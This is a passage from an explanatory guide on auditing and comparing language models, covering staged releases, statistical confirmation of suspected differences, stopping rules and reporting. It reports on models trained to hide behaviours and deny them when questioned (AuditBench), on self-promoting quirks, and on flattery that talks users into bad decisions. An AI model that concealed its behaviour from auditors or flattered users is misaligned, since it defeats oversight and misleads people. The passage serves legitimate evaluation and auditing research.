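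When an audit finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how the target learned its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. Their auditing agent had more success when models had learned the behaviour from made-up documents than from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made the behaviours even harder to find. The best tools used other models to write varied prompts for the target, which suggests that a tester with a limited budget should prioritise varied prompts.

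### Releasing in stages

Some problems are too rare for any of these methods. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a tester who reads 300 has a 97% chance of missing it. A release to 100,000 people who have one conversation each would produce about ten cases.

In a staged release, the company gives the new version to volunteers, then to a small random share of users, and then to everybody. It can stop at any stage. It has to let people describe problems in their own words, because a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. Staff read the complaints and turn them into candidate dimensions, as OpenAI did when it counted words in response to complaints about familiarity.

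Few users report problems. If one in twenty affected users did, the ten cases above would yield half a report on average. People also don't complain about what they enjoy, and someone the model has talked into a bad decision may not blame the model. So a staged release is a poor way to find flattery unless somebody also reads a random sample of conversations, with the users' permission. Unlike the other methods, a staged release also exposes real people to the faults it finds.

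Usage figures need a comparison group because topics change from month to month. A rise in mentions of goblins might come from a popular game. OpenAI reasoned that a general trend would have spread more evenly across its users, whereas the goblins clustered in one personality. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions over the same period would distinguish more directly between a change in the model and a change in what people talk about.

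### Confirming a suspected difference

All these methods produce candidate differences, and some will be due to chance. Suppose a tool proposes 40 differences after reading 20 pairs of answers, and none of them is real. Each has about a 4% chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5. If the 40 are independent, the chance that at least one splits that unevenly is 82%, so a tester who reported only the most striking result would usually have a false difference to report.

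The remedy is to keep some prompts out of the search. Before looking at them, the tester writes down what the behaviour is, which model should show more of it, who will judge, and what result will count as confirmation. Suppose the search leaves three candidates and the tester has 300 fresh prompts. A judge who doesn't know which models wrote the answers or what the tester predicted says which answer in each pair shows more of the behaviour. If the usual 5% risk of a false alarm is divided among the three candidates, each needs a split of at least 172 to 128.

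If a candidate fails, the tester can reword it and try again, but only on a different set of prompts. Rewording it until it passes on the same prompts would again let through candidates that fit only by chance.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used stricter criteria, also fixed in advance, to check 13 of the AuditBench models. Each model had to show its documented behaviour on more than 50% of prompts designed to trigger it. It also had to show it more often than the control model, Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed, although all had been deliberately trained to show their documented behaviour.

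The comparison with a control matters because the other model may have the same habit. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Bloom*. Their tool, also called Bloom, complements Petri's search for behaviours by measuring one that the tester has already described. It interprets the description, writes many situations in which the behaviour could appear, runs them with the target, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

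Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give Claude models ten quirks. Bloom distinguished the quirky version from the ordinary one for nine of them. It could not do so for the tenth, self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

Bloom's scores depend on which models run it. Scores from its best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 conversations. But in a test of one quirk, growing pep, the scores of the quirky and ordinary models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six when other models did. So if Bloom fails to confirm a difference between models, the auditor may be the cause. For a strict comparison, Bloom can send every model the same single message, which removes this source of variation but rules out long conversations.

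Confirming that the models differ doesn't show that the difference affected the verdict. VibeCheck can't establish this either because, as Dunlap and colleagues point out, an accurate answer may also strike people as engaging. To check, the tester can rewrite the answers to remove the behaviour, as described earlier for warmth, and see whether the preference changes.

### When to stop looking

Suppose the tester has a list of the differences found so far and reads *n* fresh transcripts without seeing a new kind. If new kinds appeared in a share *p* of all transcripts, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

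upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 / *n*

| Fresh transcripts with nothing new | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Stopping at 300 is reasonable for an ordinary comparison of helpfulness, but it isn't enough when a rare failure could hurt somebody or when the product has a very large audience. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update. If each had one conversation a week, a fault in 1% of conversations would have affected five million people a week.

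The limit covers all the missing kinds of difference together, but only those that the readers would notice. If they notice a new kind half the time, the limit from 300 clean transcripts is 2% instead of 1%. The limit doesn't apply to a kind they never notice, as when VibeCheck missed invented facts. The tester can roughly estimate how often the readers notice unusual differences by secretly adding some to other transcripts. If the readers spot 14 of 20, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

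The transcripts must also be independent. Anthropic's test produced 362 conversations per model by using each of 181 situations twice. If both conversations in a pair tended to go the same way, the limit would be closer to 1.6% than 0.8%. Either limit applies only to Petri's situations, which people wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and not to everyday use.

If a new kind turns up, the tester adds it to the list and restarts the count with new transcripts. Each restart is another chance to get a clean run by luck, so the tester should report how many there were. It also makes sense to fix the required number of transcripts in advance, because a tester who is tired of reading may decide that 140 is enough.

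VibeCheck uses a different rule, suited to a different purpose. Dunlap and colleagues found that after three to five rounds, new dimensions no longer helped much in guessing which model wrote an answer. But a rare behaviour barely improves those guesses, even if it is important. Suppose a formula guesses correctly 80% of the time, both overall and on the 3.4% of prompts where a behaviour like the harmful advice identifies the model perfectly. Adding that behaviour to the formula raises its accuracy by only 0.7 points. A tester who stopped when new dimensions no longer improved the guesses much could miss the difference that ought to decide the comparison.

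### Reporting the search

The wording proposed earlier for an all-else-equal claim ends with the properties that the testers did not examine. After a search, they can say more. For the invented comparison of two models at a library's help desk, the record might look like this:

| Dimension | How the testers looked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Librarians noticed it in free use; a judge compared answers to 300 fresh questions | Confirmed: Model A flattered more in 190 pairs |
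| Headings and lists | A comparison tool proposed it; same 300 questions | Confirmed: Model B used more in 211 pairs |
| Formal tone | A comparison tool proposed it; same 300 questions | Not confirmed: Model A was more formal in 158 pairs |
| Any other kind | Two librarians read both models' answers to 300 further questions | Nothing new; at most about 1% of questions, for kinds they would notice |
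| Follow-up questions, other languages, speed, price | Not examined | Unknown |

The third row belongs in the record because it shows how many candidates the testers tried, and another team may want to test that candidate with more questions. For the last two rows, the sensitivity analysis described earlier can show how strong an unknown difference would have to be to overturn the result.

The claim should mention the flattery. The librarians preferred Model A in 58% of comparisons, and a reader who learns only that will assume they preferred it for its answers. The testers can't say how much of the lead would remain without the flattery until they have compared the models with it removed.
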